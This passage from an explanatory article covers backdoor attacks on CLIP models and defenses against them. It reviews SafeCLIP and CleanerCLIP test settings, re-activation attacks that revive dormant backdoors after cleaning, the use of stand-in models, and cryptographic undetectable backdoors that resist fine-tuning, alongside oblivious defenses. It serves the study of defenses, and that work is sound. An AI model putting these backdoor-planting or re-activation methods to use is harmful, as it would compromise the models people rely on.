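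SafeCLIP also used a learning rate of 0.000001 in those tests, a tiny fraction of the rate its designers used to train from scratch. A new model could hardly have reached a clean accuracy of 20.94% at that rate, so SafeCLIP probably started from OpenAI's weights and damaged them. Singh and colleagues also tried to adapt SafeCLIP to a pretrained model, and got a clean accuracy of 39% and an ASR of 41% against Blended-Stripes. Neither attempt is a good measure of SafeCLIP, because it was designed for training from scratch.

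CleanerCLIP's settings also differed. For BadCLIP, Xun and colleagues altered 3,000 of 500,000 captions per epoch, while the 2026 tests altered 200 of 100,000. This lighter version still reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 1.61%. But BadCLIP++ has only survived the lighter version, and altering more captions might weaken it further.

### Re-activating a backdoor after cleaning

All of these tests submit the original trigger to the cleaned model, so they don't measure what happens when the attacker changes the trigger after the cleaning. Zhu, Liang and Wu, who also worked on BadCLIP, studied this case in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024). They argue that many defenses make a backdoor dormant without removing it.

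Zhu and colleagues introduced the backdoor existence coefficient to measure how much of a backdoor remains after a defense. It compares the internal activations of the backdoored model, the same model after the defense, and a clean model. The coefficient is near 1 if the defended model still processes triggered images much as the backdoored model did, and near 0 if it behaves more like the clean model. They found that models could have a low attack success rate and still keep much of the backdoor by this measure.

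A model with a low ASR can still have a backdoor, because ASR depends only on the model's final decisions. Suppose cleaning lowers the similarity between a dog image with the trigger and the banana caption from 0.30 to 0.20, while the image's similarity to the dog caption rises to 0.22. The attack now fails on this image, but it would succeed again if the banana caption's similarity rose by just over 0.02 relative to the dog caption's.

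The re-activation attack tries to produce such a shift by adding a small optimized change to the original trigger. The same change works across many images. An attacker with access to the cleaned model can calculate it directly. Zhu and colleagues also developed versions for attackers who can only query the model, or who optimize the change on a different model and transfer it. They report that re-activation works on both CLIP and ordinary image classifiers.

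Knowing the defense helps the attacker even after the backdoor has been planted. An attacker who learns that a company cleans its models with CleanCLIP can run CleanCLIP on a copy of the poisoned model and use the result as a stand-in for the company's cleaned model. The data and settings would differ, but a change to the input that works on several stand-ins might also work on the company's model. A defender can make this harder by keeping the cleaned weights and settings private and by limiting queries.

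Small optimized changes can also fool models that never had a backdoor, so re-activation is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it is easier in the cleaned model than a similar attack is on a model that never had one. A surviving backdoor is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary vulnerability in the case of BadCLIP, whose patch resembles an adversarial patch from the start. For users, though, the risk is similar whether the model has kept a backdoor or is just easy to fool.

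Measured ASRs are therefore best read as lower bounds on what a persistent attacker could achieve. The PAR and BadCLIP++ papers report no re-activation tests. PAR might resist re-activation better than CleanCLIP because it moves the embeddings further, but even a large move may not remove the link between trigger and target.

### What theory can and can't guarantee

Cryptography can make some backdoors impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives a construction based on digital signatures. The attacker adds a check that changes the classifier's output whenever the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, a user who can query both the original and the altered classifier can't efficiently find even one input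 on which they differ.

In principle, this works for any classifier, including one built on CLIP. But the attacker must be able to change the model, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data. The result also assumes that the user can only query the model. Someone who downloads CLIP can inspect its weights and architecture, and might notice an added signature check.

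The same paper has a stronger result that holds even when users can inspect everything, but it covers only some simple types of model. One of these, random Fourier features, computes a fixed set of random features and trains only a linear classifier on top. The attacker draws the features from a doctored distribution that no efficient algorithm can tell from the honest one, assuming a certain mathematical problem is hard. CLIP learns its features from data, so this proof doesn't apply to it.

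Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a backdoor persist by converting a network into an equivalent one whose gradient is zero, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This would defeat every fine-tuning defense, but a CLIP model that didn't respond to fine-tuning at all would look suspicious. Plain fine-tuning did change a model backdoored with BadCLIP++, lowering its clean accuracy from 58.92% to 54.12%, but the backdoor survived. No theorem shows that this backdoor must survive every kind of cleaning.

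An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, because a defender can clean every model without knowing which ones are poisoned. PAR can be used this way, though it lowers a clean model's accuracy by about five points. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves that in certain cases a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. The guarantees depend on the structure of the correct labels, not on how the attacker built the model.

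A simple example shows the idea. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits and that the correct label $f$ follows the rule

$$
f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r),
$$

where $r$ is a random string and $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying, so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. To label a suspicious input $x$, the defender never submits $x$ itself. The defender asks the model about $x \oplus r$ and $r$ and combines the two answers. Each query looks completely random on its own, so the attacker's trigger is no longer there to activate the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new random strings makes an error less likely still.

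The paper proves results of this kind for labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for another class of functions in which a few simple patterns explain much of the output. The defender only needs to query the model. Labels for natural images aren't known to have this structure. Adding a random image to a photo of a dog mostly produces noise, and no known formula recovers the label "dog" from CLIP's outputs on two noisy images.
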